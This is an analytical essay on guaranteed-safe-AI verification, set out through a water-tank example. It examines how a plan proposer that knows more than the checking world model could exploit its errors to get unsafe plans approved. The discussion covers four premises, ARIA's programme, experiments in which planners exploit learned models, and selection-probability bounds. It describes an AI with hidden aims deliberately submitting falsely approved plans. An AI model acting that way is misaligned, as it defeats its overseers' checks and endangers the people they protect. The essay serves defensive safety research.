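# When an AI that proposes plans knows more about the world than the model used to check them

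## How a plan is checked against a world model, and what the proposer may know beyond it

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for getting useful work out of a powerful AI system without having to trust it. The system may suggest any plan, but nobody carries it out until a separate procedure has used a mathematical description of the world to prove that the plan's consequences would be acceptable, or to put a low enough upper bound on the probability that they would not be. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named the family and gave it a general definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Part of their case is that testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. A proof, by contrast, covers every case that the mathematical description contains.

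A weakness of this design is that the system proposing the plans may predict the world better than the world model used to check them, and may then be able to tell where the check goes wrong.

### The three parts of the check

The proposer is the AI system that generates plans for approval. In Dalrymple and colleagues' approach, checking those plans requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. This section calls the world model the checking model, because a capable proposer usually has its own model of the world and the two are easy to confuse.

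Given a state of the world and an action, the checking model returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. Formally, it is a function m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)), where S is the set of world states, A is the set of actions, and O is the set of observations. Δ stands for probability distributions and P for subsets. The returned set has one member when the modellers can give odds for what comes next and several when they can't, in which case the plan has to be acceptable under every distribution in the set.

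The safety specification defines precisely which outcomes are acceptable. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a model. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from everything seen and done so far, and a fixed plan is the simplest kind. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives the example of requiring that the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing stay below one in ten thousand. The verifier computes or estimates the number for a given pair, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permitted range.

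These parts vary widely in strength. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at 1 and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure at 9, and they want 8 or better. They grade world models from 0 to 5. A trained black-box simulator gets 1, causal models that human experts have fully audited get 3, and formally verified abstractions of the laws of physics get 4. One system may combine models of different grades, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

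The definition doesn't depend on how the proposer works internally. Most of its appeal is that the proposer can be a neural network nobody knows how to interpret, and the guarantee is the same if its plan passes the check.

### One plan through the check

Suppose a water company lets an AI system schedule the pump that fills a town's storage tank. At 10 p.m. the tank holds 500 cubic metres. The safety specification requires it to hold at least 200 cubic metres, the reserve for fighting fires, at all times until 7 a.m. The checking model has two rules: a running pump adds 100 cubic metres an hour, and the town draws between 20 and 40 cubic metres an hour.

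The proposer submits a plan that switches the pump off at ten and on again at five. The verifier assumes the heaviest draw that the model allows, 40 cubic metres an hour for seven hours, and calculates that the tank will hold 220 cubic metres at five o'clock, its lowest level of the night. The plan passes, but if the pump were off for eight hours, the tank would fall to 180 cubic metres and the verifier would reject the plan.

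Now suppose that a water main cracked that afternoon and leaks 15 cubic metres an hour. On a night of heavy demand the tank loses 55 cubic metres an hour and holds 115 at five o'clock. The town has lost its fire reserve under a plan with a correct proof. Such a plan, which passes the check and violates the specification in reality, is a false approval. (On a quiet night, with a draw of 25, the tank would still hold 220 cubic metres and nobody would notice anything.)

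The formal definition makes this unsurprising, because the verifier computes a number from a policy and a model, without using the real town. A separate condition in the definition connects the model to the town. The model should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, "if feasible", conservatively overapproximate them, so that its set of possible outcomes always includes what really happens. Whether the guarantee holds in the real town depends heavily on whether this is feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize this and want the model to include its own uncertainty, so that a known rate of error per step, for instance, weakens the guarantee by a known amount. They add that every strategy for safe AI rests on some assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right as a comparison with other strategies, but it leaves open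 what happens when the proposer is best placed to spot a false assumption.

### What the proposer may know

A proposer has a knowledge advantage when it predicts some safety-relevant outcomes more accurately than the checking model does. The water company's proposer would have one if it had read the repair crew's messages, or had worked out from the afternoon's readings that the tank is emptying too fast. A proposer can have this advantage without being cleverer overall, since it could predict the leak better than the checking model does and everything else worse.

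Skill at finding proofs is not a knowledge advantage over the world model either. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a prover trained only on mathematics and computer science, which would become expert at proofs but know almost nothing about the world outside those fields.

Still, there are reasons to expect the proposer to know more than the model contains. In Dalrymple's workflow, AI systems held to "roughly human-level" help people write the models and specifications, while the systems that search for proofs and act in the world are "potentially strongly superhuman". Teams of people then audit the models, because the certification treats them as ground truth. A model that people can read and approve is unlikely to contain everything a strongly superhuman system has learned. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, says it is meant for AI systems that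 may no longer be safe to interact with directly, because they may be able to model and exploit human psychology. Such a system would presumably know things about people that no audited model contains.

The advantage can come from four sources, and a proposer may draw on several at once.

The model may lack a fact. For example, a satnav sends a driver towards a bridge that closed this morning, while a neighbour who had heard the news would have gone round. The map includes the bridge and records whether it is open, but that record is out of date. Improving the model's physics does not fix this problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not settle whether a given molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

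The model may omit a variable. A satnav designed only for cars has no entry for the vehicle's height, so it will direct a lorry under a low bridge even when every entry in its map is correct and up to date. In computer security, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware, which a proof about the software does not cover.

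The model may be less detailed than the proposer's knowledge. A regional forecast gives one overnight temperature for a whole valley, two degrees above freezing, but a gardener at the bottom of the valley knows that her plot freezes on such nights. The forecast includes temperature, and its figure may be exactly right as an average. Modellers often leave out detail on purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that a more abstract description can make a specification easier to express and a proof easier to find, though its predictions may be less accurate.

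Finally, the verifier may have less computation than the proposer. Two chess players can look at the same board and know the same rules, yet one sees a mate in six that the other misses. If the verifier demands a complete proof, it will reject any plan whose consequences it cannot work out, so the company loses some good plans but a shortage of computation lets no bad ones through. Bad plans can get through when the verifier accepts an estimate instead, say from a million simulated nights, and the proposer has found a rare bad night that the sample missed. They can also get through when the modellers simplify the model to make the proof feasible, because the verifier then works at a coarser level of detail.

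A phone call can supply a missing fact, whereas a missing variable means rebuilding the model, and extra computing power does nothing for either.

### The argument in four premises

A knowledge advantage does no damage by itself. The proposer could know about the leak and report it, or could simply never submit a plan that the leak makes dangerous. To get from the advantage to a failure of the check takes four premises:

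1. The check approves some plans that are unsafe in reality.
2. The proposer can tell which plans these are.
3. The proposer has a reason to prefer one of them.
4. The proposer is free to submit it, and nothing stops the plan in time.

If all four hold, an unsafe plan goes ahead, and it goes ahead because the proposer picked it.

Premise 1 is deliberately weak, since a single false approval among a billion approved plans would make it true.

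The proposer's knowledge advantage enters at premise 2. The proposer has to know, or guess well, both what a plan would really do and what result the check will give. Knowing about the leak is of limited use if the proposer has no idea whether the checking model also includes it.

Premise 3 can hold even if the proposer wishes the town no harm. Suppose the company scores the proposer on the night's electricity bill, so that every hour with the pump off improves the score. Given the leak, the pump can stay off for at most five whole hours on a night of heavy demand without cutting into the reserve, but the check allows seven. A proposer that cares only about the score therefore has a reason to propose seven. A proposer with a hidden aim would also satisfy the premise.

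Premise 4 covers everything around the check. The company might accept only schedules from a short fixed list, or it might install a runtime monitor, which compares the checking model's predictions with observations while the plan runs and triggers a fallback when they diverge. Here the fallback would turn the pump on once the tank was losing more than 40 cubic metres an hour. Whether the fallback comes in time depends on how fast the harm arrives and whether anyone can undo it.

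The argument needs all four premises, so a defender of the check has to defeat only one, but has to defeat it reliably. If a premise fails on most nights, the argument can still hold on the nights when it doesn't.

### Where ARIA's programme stands

The main funded attempt to build such a check is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Dalrymple started it in 2024 around the idea of a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that lets an autonomous system operate only within agreed specifications. The programme had three technical areas: a language and platform for models, specifications and proofs; machine learning, to build the models and train controllers that a verifier can check; and applications, such as balancing electricity grids. By April 2025 the applications area had nine research teams, according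 to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

The programme changed course on 28 November 2025. In the interview announcing the change, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had exceeded his expectations. He expected that many of the abilities the machine-learning area was meant to develop would soon arrive by default, and thought it more likely than not that he would select no team for its main phase. ARIA therefore stopped the selection and moved the £18 million meant for a single non-profit body to the tools. The funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists the area as cancelled.

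ARIA next changed the applications area, dropping a planned call for projects that would control physical systems and turning to cybersecurity. According to the programme page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not become openly available. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Dalrymple has moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, now directs it.

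Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, adds a second reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme, which runs to the end of 2027, therefore now aims to make society more resilient. Its two remaining technical areas are tooling and applications.

The revised thesis also divides the labour differently. Fleets of AI agents write the code and the formal models and search for proofs, while the proof checker "stays small and trusted". People audit the specifications and the assumptions, where Ammann writes that the need for trust concentrates as proof search scales up. A small proof checker protects well against bad proofs but not against false assumptions, because it contains no information about water mains or anything else in the world. The agents also help write the assumptions, since Ammann wants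 people and AI to write the world models together. Her thesis does not repeat the human-level limit that Dalrymple's workflow placed on the AI systems that help write those models.

Such a check probably works better for cybersecurity than for a town's water supply, because people wrote the software and can describe its behaviour almost exactly. Even so, ARIA's current call asks for proofs under "clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and these could omit a variable as easily as any other model could. Ammann's working assumption is that AI agents can greatly speed up formal verification without anyone having to trust them blindly. She concedes that how much they can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and she lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

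## When an error in the checking model can be exploited

Premise 1 is that the check approves some plans that are unsafe in reality. Errors in the checking model don't guarantee this. Any model of a town's water supply is wrong about something, but many of its errors don't affect which plans the company carries out.

### Errors that change a decision and errors that don't

Suppose the water company has two possible schedules. Plan A stops pumping for six hours and then starts an old pump. Plan B stops pumping for seven hours and then starts a new one. The company wants the tank's lowest level of the night to be as high as possible, and never below the fire reserve of 200 cubic metres. The verifier assumes a draw of 40 cubic metres an hour. At that rate, the lowest level is 260 cubic metres under plan A and 220 under plan B, so both plans pass and A ranks first.

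| What the model has wrong | True lowest level, plan A | True lowest level, plan B | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town draws only 20 cubic metres an hour | 380 | 360 | None |
| The old pump is worn and adds only 25 cubic metres an hour | 215 | 220 | The model ranks the worse plan first |
| A main leaks 5 cubic metres an hour | 230 | 185 | The check approves plan B, which is unsafe |

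The largest errors in the table, 120 and 140 cubic metres, change nothing, while an error of 35 costs the town its fire reserve.

An error in the checking model is exploitable if it makes the model rank a worse plan above a better one or approve an unsafe plan. Rankings matter even though the verifier only passes or rejects plans, because the company will normally want the best plan that passes, and a proposer may use the model to compare its own drafts.

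### Almost every imperfect model ranks some pair the wrong way

The theoretical paper *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) concludes that, for large sets of policies, a modeller cannot limit a model's errors to those that never rank a worse plan above a better one.

The paper treats the world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition model that gives the probability of each next state after each action. Every step earns a reward. The value J of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. Let T be the true transition model and T′ the imperfect one. The two are exploitable if the available policies include a pair, π and π′, for which

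J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

In other words, π is really the better policy and the model ranks π′ above it.

This definition allows a milder error, in which the model rates two policies as equal when one is really better but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Many engineers would accept such a model. The theorems concern whether one exists. They exclude two degenerate cases, models that give every policy the same value and models that rank all policies exactly as reality does.

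No such model exists if policies may change their rule from one time step to the next, because any model that departs at all from the true ranking then reverses some pair of policies. The argument is roughly as follows. The value of a blend of policies changes linearly with the proportions under any transition model. So if the model rates two policies equal when one is actually better, mixing a small amount of some other policy into one of them will make the model prefer the worse one.

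Policies that keep one rule throughout are harder to analyse because their values don't change linearly with their action probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same result for any set of these policies that contains an open set, meaning at least one policy together with every policy that slight changes to its action probabilities would produce. At each policy, one direction of change raises the true value fastest, and one raises the model's value fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change raises the true value but lowers the model's value, so the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. If they coincide throughout the open set, the model has to agree with reality about every policy, because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function in one small region determines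 its behaviour everywhere.

Reversed pairs also occur among good policies that someone might submit, because the policies whose value is within a fixed distance of the best achievable, however small, contain an open set. The policies that are almost but not quite deterministic also contain an open set, so reversed pairs occur among them too.

A fixed list of policies contains no open set, so the theorem doesn't cover it. For errors in the reward function, Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under mild conditions, for any finite list of policies and any reward function, there is a different reward function that still distinguishes between policies and never reverses the original order of any two. This guarantee does not extend to transition models. The paper's counterexample has two states and three policies: one earns the full reward at every step, one never earns any, and one earns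 it in a single state only. No imperfect but harmless model exists in this case, because every possible transition model ranks the three policies in the same order.

Nobody can exploit anything in this example either, so although it disproves the general guarantee, it doesn't show that short lists are dangerous. The paper leaves open which finite lists are safe.

### How far ahead a slightly wrong model can be trusted

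A reversal may be too small to matter. The paper therefore relaxes its definition and calls two transition models ε-exploitable if some pair of policies differs in value by more than ε in reality and by more than ε in the opposite direction according to the model. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, there is no such pair as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

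The discount factor γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay, so an effective horizon of 10 means that roughly ten steps matter. The model's error δ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the model's probability for any set of next states and the true probability.

Suppose the model is never off by more than one percentage point (δ = 0.01) and the designer accepts reversals worth one step's full reward (ε = 1). Then (1 − ε)² = 0 and √(4ε/δ) = √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11, and plans can extend about 11 steps ahead.

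The paper's worst case shows where the limit comes from. It can be retold with two pumps, one that never fails and one with a one-in-a-hundred chance each hour of breaking down for good, which the model mixes up. Each hour of pumping earns a reward of 1. At an effective horizon of 11 hours, the sound pump is worth 11 and the faulty one 10, so relying on the model and choosing the faulty pump loses exactly 1. At 100 hours, the sound pump is worth 100 and the faulty one about 50, so the same hourly error loses about half the available reward. With ε at 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ, so planning ten times as far requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

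Most models will do better than the worst case. The paper compares a few small models at an effective horizon of 10, over a family of policies with one adjustable number. In that family, the largest reversal is 0.66 for a model with δ = 0.81 and 4.35 for a nominally more accurate one with δ = 0.64. The formula allows reversals above 8.5 for both. A model with δ = 0.14 reverses nothing in the family. δ therefore limits the damage a model can do, but is a poor guide to how much a particular model will do.

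The cap is of little use when the model lacks an important fact. δ is set by the worst state and action anywhere, so a single situation in which the model rules out what actually happens raises it to 1. H then falls to 1 + ε, barely more than a single step of planning. The water company would also need to know δ to use the formula, and it can hardly estimate δ if it doesn't know about the leak.

### From reversed rankings to false approvals

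These theorems do not establish premise 1. They prove that a reversed pair exists, but that alone is no reason to think a planner will find it. They also concern rankings by reward, whereas the verifier approves or rejects each plan against a safety threshold.

The checking model can rank plans in the wrong order and still be right about whether each one is acceptable. The worn pump reverses the order of plans A and B, but both keep the fire reserve. With the leak, the ranking can be right while some verdicts are wrong. Every extra hour without pumping lowers the tank both in the model and in reality, so the model correctly ranks schedules that differ only in how long they go without pumping, but the check still approves some that use part of the reserve.

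An error in the checking model can be exploited if it makes the model too optimistic about even one plan. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a hypothetical robot moving towards an obstacle hidden from view. The robot's internal state stops tracking the obstacle's position, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner takes it. A delay in carrying out commands may then leave too little time to stop.

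The proof of the safe horizon contains a bound that is more directly relevant to approval than the theorem itself. If h is the effective horizon, the model's error about the value of any single policy is at most h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ). With δ = 0.01, this bound is 1 at a horizon of 11 and nearly 50 at a horizon of 100. If a specification sets a minimum value, a check that requires the model's estimate to exceed that minimum by the bound cannot approve a policy whose true value is too low. Conservative models build in similar margins. At a horizon of 100, however, the margin is nearly half the maximum possible value, so the check would reject many good plans.

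The ordinary check has no such margin, so premise 1 needs its own evidence. The theorems show that exploitable errors are very hard to rule out on large sets of policies, but experiments are needed to show whether planners find them.

### Planners that find the errors by search

A planner that can test as many plans as it likes against a model can find errors that inflate its plans' scores, even without outside knowledge. In the best-known demonstration, *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 runs of a random player in the video game Doom and trained neural networks on them to predict the next moment of the game, including whether the player dies. They then trained a very small controller, with 1,088 adjustable numbers, entirely inside this learned model. The player has to dodge fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. A setting called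 temperature controls how random the model's predictions are.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random player | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller got a nearly perfect score in the model but did no better than random play in the real game. Raising the temperature made the model more random and harder to exploit. The score in the real game was highest at a temperature of 1.15. At 1.30 it was lower but varied much less from game to game.

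The top row is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never shoot, whatever the player does, so the controller had no exploit to find and never learned to dodge. Ha and Schmidhuber noticed better evidence in their early runs, where the controller had learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. The player can't do either in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes the agent as optimizing against "the quirks of a neural network".

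Ha and Schmidhuber also note that the controller's input included the hidden state of the predicting network, which is the memory the network uses to generate the next moment. They compare this to giving a player the game engine's internal memory instead of just the screen, and suggest that it let the controller look for ways to manipulate that memory directly. They didn't test this explanation, but it is an early reason to ask how much of a checking model a proposer should see.

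The same thing happens with much newer models. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied world models released by other groups, which predict the features of future camera images from a sequence of actions. The usual planner for such models, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end nearest the goal, samples again around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers carried out the current plan in a simulator to see whether it got better or worse as the search went on.

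In a task called Wall, an agent has to get through a door into another room. The plan succeeded on 56 per cent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, even though the predicted distance from the goal kept falling. The final plan after 30 rounds failed on 52 per cent of the problems that the planner had solved at some point in those rounds. Across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, this rate ranged from 0 to 68 per cent. It was at least 14 per cent in seven of them and 8 per cent or less in the other six.

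A candidate plan can score well because it is good or because the model underestimates how badly it will turn out, and each round of selection favours both kinds. Early on, the candidates differ a lot in real quality. On Wall, Tian and colleagues found that about 85 per cent of a difference in predicted score between two candidates carried over to their real results at round 10. By round 20 only 44 per cent did, so from then on the planner was choosing between candidates mainly on the basis of the model's errors.

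They also traced the main mistake on Wall. In the released training data, the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the position labels. The model learned both figures, so it predicted only half the true change in position, and the failing plans used actions that were too large. After the researchers corrected the labels and trained the model a little further, success rose from 39 to 82 per cent and the rate of lost problems fell from 52 to 5 per cent. The planner had no access to the labels. It arrived at the oversized actions by trying 9,000 action sequences per problem and keeping what scored best. A proposer that knew about the labelling error could have chosen oversized actions without that search.

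On Wall and on a task of moving a cube with a robot arm, the bad plans could hardly be detected from the model's own output. The predicted score distinguished plans that would fail from plans that would work about as well as random guessing. The predicted endings didn't look strange either. On Wall, all but one were as close to the training data as a real image is.

A model's uncertainty can reveal some exploitable errors but miss others. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) take the common view that exploitation is in practice concentrated where the model is uncertain because its training data are thin. In their example, a plan reaches the exit of a maze in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall, and anyone watching would object. Uncertainty does catch some of the errors on Wall. When Tian and colleagues penalized plans on which five versions of the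 model disagreed, success rose from 39 to 61 per cent. But versions that learn from the same wrong labels can agree on the same error, so the penalty can miss it.

The cross-entropy method's robustness to model error on one maze task seems to come more from the task than from the planner. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared two planners on that task by measuring the gap between the result the model predicted and the result in a simulator. The gap was large for a planner that follows the model's gradients, adjusting the actions step by step in whichever direction most improves the prediction. The cross-entropy method had practically no gap, and Agrawal and colleagues concluded that it appears more robust to model error. Tian and colleagues ran the same method with the same family of model and also found that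 it lost no solved problems on the maze, but it lost half on the Wall task.

Agrawal and colleagues also tried to repair the model by running the gradient planner's plans in the simulator and training the model further on what really happened. On the maze, this raised success from 68 to 88 per cent. On Wall and a block-pushing task it brought no improvement, and it did not reduce the gap between prediction and result. Finding and correcting errors is apparently not enough when the planner can exploit others.

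Short horizons and frequent replanning help, as the safe-horizon formula suggests. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns when swinging up a jointed pendulum, and attributes this to a short prediction horizon and a new plan at every step. On Wall, the cross-entropy method reached 88 per cent once it could make a second plan and each search stopped after ten rounds. That result is reassuring only where a bad first plan does no lasting harm.

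Exploitation would be most likely on long tasks. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes it in robots that learn inside a video-generating model. The video shows a successful grasp where the real gripper fails, and training then rewards the robot for the imaginary success. The paper's method makes the video model more stable, starts some imagined runs close to the difficult moments so that there is less to predict, and retrains the model once on the improved robot's behaviour. Average success rose from 40.5 to 69.5 per cent. An earlier method without these precautions reached 50.9 per cent and gained nothing on the longest tasks. Because the methods differ in several ways, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference was due to exploitation.

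All the models in these experiments are neural networks trained on recorded data, which puts them near the bottom of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for world models. A model that people had written as explicit rules and audited would probably have fewer errors in unusual situations for a search to find. But the error on Wall was a plain mistake about how far an action moves things, and the model had passed the usual test of accuracy. Explicit rules could contain a similar mistake, such as a wrong capacity figure for a pump.

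## How the proposer's extra knowledge changes the odds of failure

Even a checking model with known faults can support a guarantee, as long as somebody can say how often it is wrong. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a specification that covers n steps and a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan that provably meets the specification in the model should then meet it in reality with probability at least

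(1 − ε)^n.

The plan is safe if the model is right at every step. If ε is 0.001, the model is right at the first step with probability at least 0.999, at the first two with probability at least 0.999², and so on. A 100-step plan is therefore safe with probability at least 0.999^100, or about 0.905. The true figure may be higher, since many errors do no harm.

Multiplying in this way requires the chance of an error at each step to stay below ε whatever happened at earlier steps. If ε only limits the chance of an error at each step taken separately, the chances add up to at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, so the plan is still safe with probability at least 0.9. The exact form of the bound therefore matters much less than which plans ε describes.

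### An average over tested plans is not enough

The bound holds if ε limits the error for every plan the proposer might submit, but it can fail if ε is the average error over the plans tested.

Suppose the water company tests 1,000 plans of 100 steps each and finds that the model was wrong at 100 of the 100,000 steps, an average error rate of 0.001 per step. If the errors are spread evenly, any plan the proposer picks is safe with probability about 0.905 or better. But all 100 errors could belong to a single plan that the model gets wrong at every step. A plan picked at random is then safe with probability at least 0.999, which is better than the bound. If the proposer picks the one bad plan, though, the proof gives no assurance that it is safe.

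The footnote requires only "reason to believe" that the model is wrong with probability at most ε. If that reason is a record of tests, Dalrymple and colleagues' own objection to testing applies, since test results hold only if the inputs in use resemble the inputs in the tests. In their example, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. The conditions would then change even though nobody wanted the car to fail. A proposer changes the conditions every time it chooses a plan, and if it knows where the model is worst, it can choose plans that rely on those parts of the model.

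A model can perform very well on average and still fail badly in the worst case. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gave the example of AlphaZero, which plays games at a superhuman level but is highly vulnerable to deliberate attack. The article raised the possibility that worst-case reliability would keep lagging behind average ability, which would let a main AI system exploit the helper systems that developers use to align it.

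*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees of both kinds for an agent that changes its behaviour only when its world model predicts a gain larger than the model's possible error. The less demanding guarantee uses earlier proposals with known results to estimate that possible error. The designer chooses a failure rate, say 5 per cent, and the model's error on a new proposal then exceeds the estimate at most 5 per cent of the time, provided that the new proposal arises in the same way as the earlier ones. A proposer that searches for the model's errors breaks this condition. Even when the condition holds, more than 5 per cent of accepted proposals could be harmful, because the rate applies to all proposals, including those the agent rejects. If the agent accepts only one in ten, up to half of the accepted ones could be harmful.

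The more expensive guarantee comes from an audit that samples every combination of state and action. It limits the model's largest error, as the safe horizon in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also does, so it stays valid however the proposer chooses. The proposer may even read the audit first. With D states, m combinations of state and action, and n samples of each combination, the audit establishes with probability 1 − α that the observed frequencies are nowhere wrong by more than

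√[(D ln 2 + ln(4m/α)) / 2n].

For the water company, ten tank levels and a pump that is either on or off give D = 10 and m = 20. To be 95 per cent confident that the error is at most 0.01, the company would need about 71,500 hours of observation for each combination, or some 160 years in all. An error of at most 0.001 would take a hundred times as long. Physics can shorten this enormously, since a few measurements establish what a pump delivers, but the guarantee then depends on the physical rules having the right form. The audit is also valid only if its list of states is complete and the town stays the same afterwards. If the proposer knows that a main cracked last week, no number of samples taken before the crack will remove that advantage.

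### Choosing among many approved plans

Suppose that each approved plan has a small probability ε of being a false approval, independently of the others. (ε is now a rate per plan instead of per step.) A single plan is sound with probability 1 − ε, and N plans are all sound with probability (1 − ε)^N. A proposer that can recognise a false approval and wants one therefore finds one among N approved plans with probability

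1 − (1 − ε)^N.

When one approved plan in 10,000 is a false approval, so that ε = 0.0001, the odds are as follows.

| Approved plans to choose from | Chance that at least one is a false approval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | about 10% |
| 10,000 | about 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% |

N is the number of plans that the proposer considers and expects to pass. The company may see only one of them, with a valid proof, and not know how many others there were.

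It is hard to test enough plans to guard against this. To be 95 per cent confident that ε is no more than 0.0001, the company would have to carry out about 30,000 randomly chosen approved plans without a failure. If ε is exactly 0.0001, a proposer with 30,000 approved plans to choose from has a 95 per cent chance of finding a false approval. Both figures come from (1 − ε)^N, which is the chance that all N tests succeed and also the chance that the proposer finds no false approval among N plans. To hold the proposer's chance down to 1 per cent with the same confidence, the company would have to test about 300 times as many plans as the proposer can choose from.

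A second checking model gives only limited protection. Dalrymple and colleagues observe, in discussing the fault trees used in safety engineering, that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n times, and fail independently, both fail together at most once in n² times. So two models that each wrongly approve one plan in 100 would together wrongly approve about one in 10,000, if their errors were independent. That is a large improvement for a plan picked at random, but it only brings the company to the rate in the table, at which a proposer with 10,000 plans still gets at least one wrongly approved more often than not. And if both models lack the same fact, their errors won't be independent.

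The formula assumes independence, which is unrealistic for plans that concern the same town, because a leak makes every long stop in pumping unsafe at once. If the approved plans were either all false approvals or all sound, a wider choice would not help the proposer, whose chance would stay at ε however large N was. At the other extreme, if no two approved plans were false approvals together, the chance would be Nε, up to a maximum of 1. The independent case is close to this upper limit when N is small, at 9.5 per cent against 10 per cent for 1,000 plans. N should probably count plans that rely on different assumptions, so that fifty small variations on one pumping schedule count as little more than one.

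The proposer also needs to recognise a false approval when it finds one. If it recognises only one in ten, ε in the formula falls to a tenth of its value, and the proposer needs ten times as many plans for the same odds. It might well miss some, because it may be unsure what the checking model contains. But needing ten times as many plans isn't much of an obstacle for a system that can generate millions.

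### A limit on how selective the proposer can be

There is a bound that holds whatever the proposer knows or wants. Suppose testing draws approved plans at random with certain probabilities, and a share ε of the draws are false approvals. Now let the proposer choose, but in such a way that no plan becomes more than C times likelier than it was in testing. The chance of getting a false approval is the sum of the chances of getting each particular one. Each of these has grown by a factor of C at most, so their sum has too, and the proposer's plan is a false approval with probability at most

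Cε.

With ε at 0.0001, a proposer limited to C = 10 fails at most once in 1,000 times, and one limited to C = 100 fails at most once in 100. If testing draws each of N plans with equal probability and the proposer can choose any one of them with certainty, C equals N and the bound becomes Nε, the upper limit reached above. With 10,000 plans or more, this bound is at least 1, so it provides no guarantee.

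*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, gives an example with apples. If a large heap contains one rotten apple, taking one at random is very likely safe, but someone who selects as hard as possible by the wrong criterion might be choosing from only bad apples. The idea of limiting selection relative to a trusted source of options goes back to Jessica Taylor's work on "quantilizers" at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. A quantilizer ranks options by score and picks at random from, say, the best 1 per cent, so that C = 100. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the motive with the example of a system that is meant to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

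*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a numerical example. An agent looks for states of the world with a high reward, but up to 0.1 per cent of the states display a false reward and may be worth nothing. An agent that chooses the highest displayed reward could therefore get zero. The paper's alternative is to pick at random among all states that display about 0.97 or more, out of a maximum of 1. If such states are common enough, this agent loses at most about 0.06 on average. The Cε bound accounts for half of that loss. If the eligible states are 3.2 per cent of the total, C is about 32, so the agent lands on a corrupt state at most 3.2 per cent of the time. The other half comes from accepting 0.97 instead of 1.

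The bound depends on how well the tests cover the plans the proposer might write. If the proposer can write a plan that testing had no chance of drawing, there is no finite C, and a small ε doesn't protect against failure. This is a problem for a system meant to propose plans that people wouldn't have thought of.

### Four proposers with the same approved plans

Let four proposers choose from the same 10,000 approved plans, of which each is independently a false approval with probability 0.0001.

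| Proposer | Chance that it submits a false approval |
|---|---|
| Picks at random | 0.01% |
| Only maximises the model's score | Anywhere from almost 0 to about 63%, depending on how the errors affect the score |
| Knows the errors and has aims that a false approval serves | About 63% |
| Knows the errors and shares the company's aims | Almost 0 |

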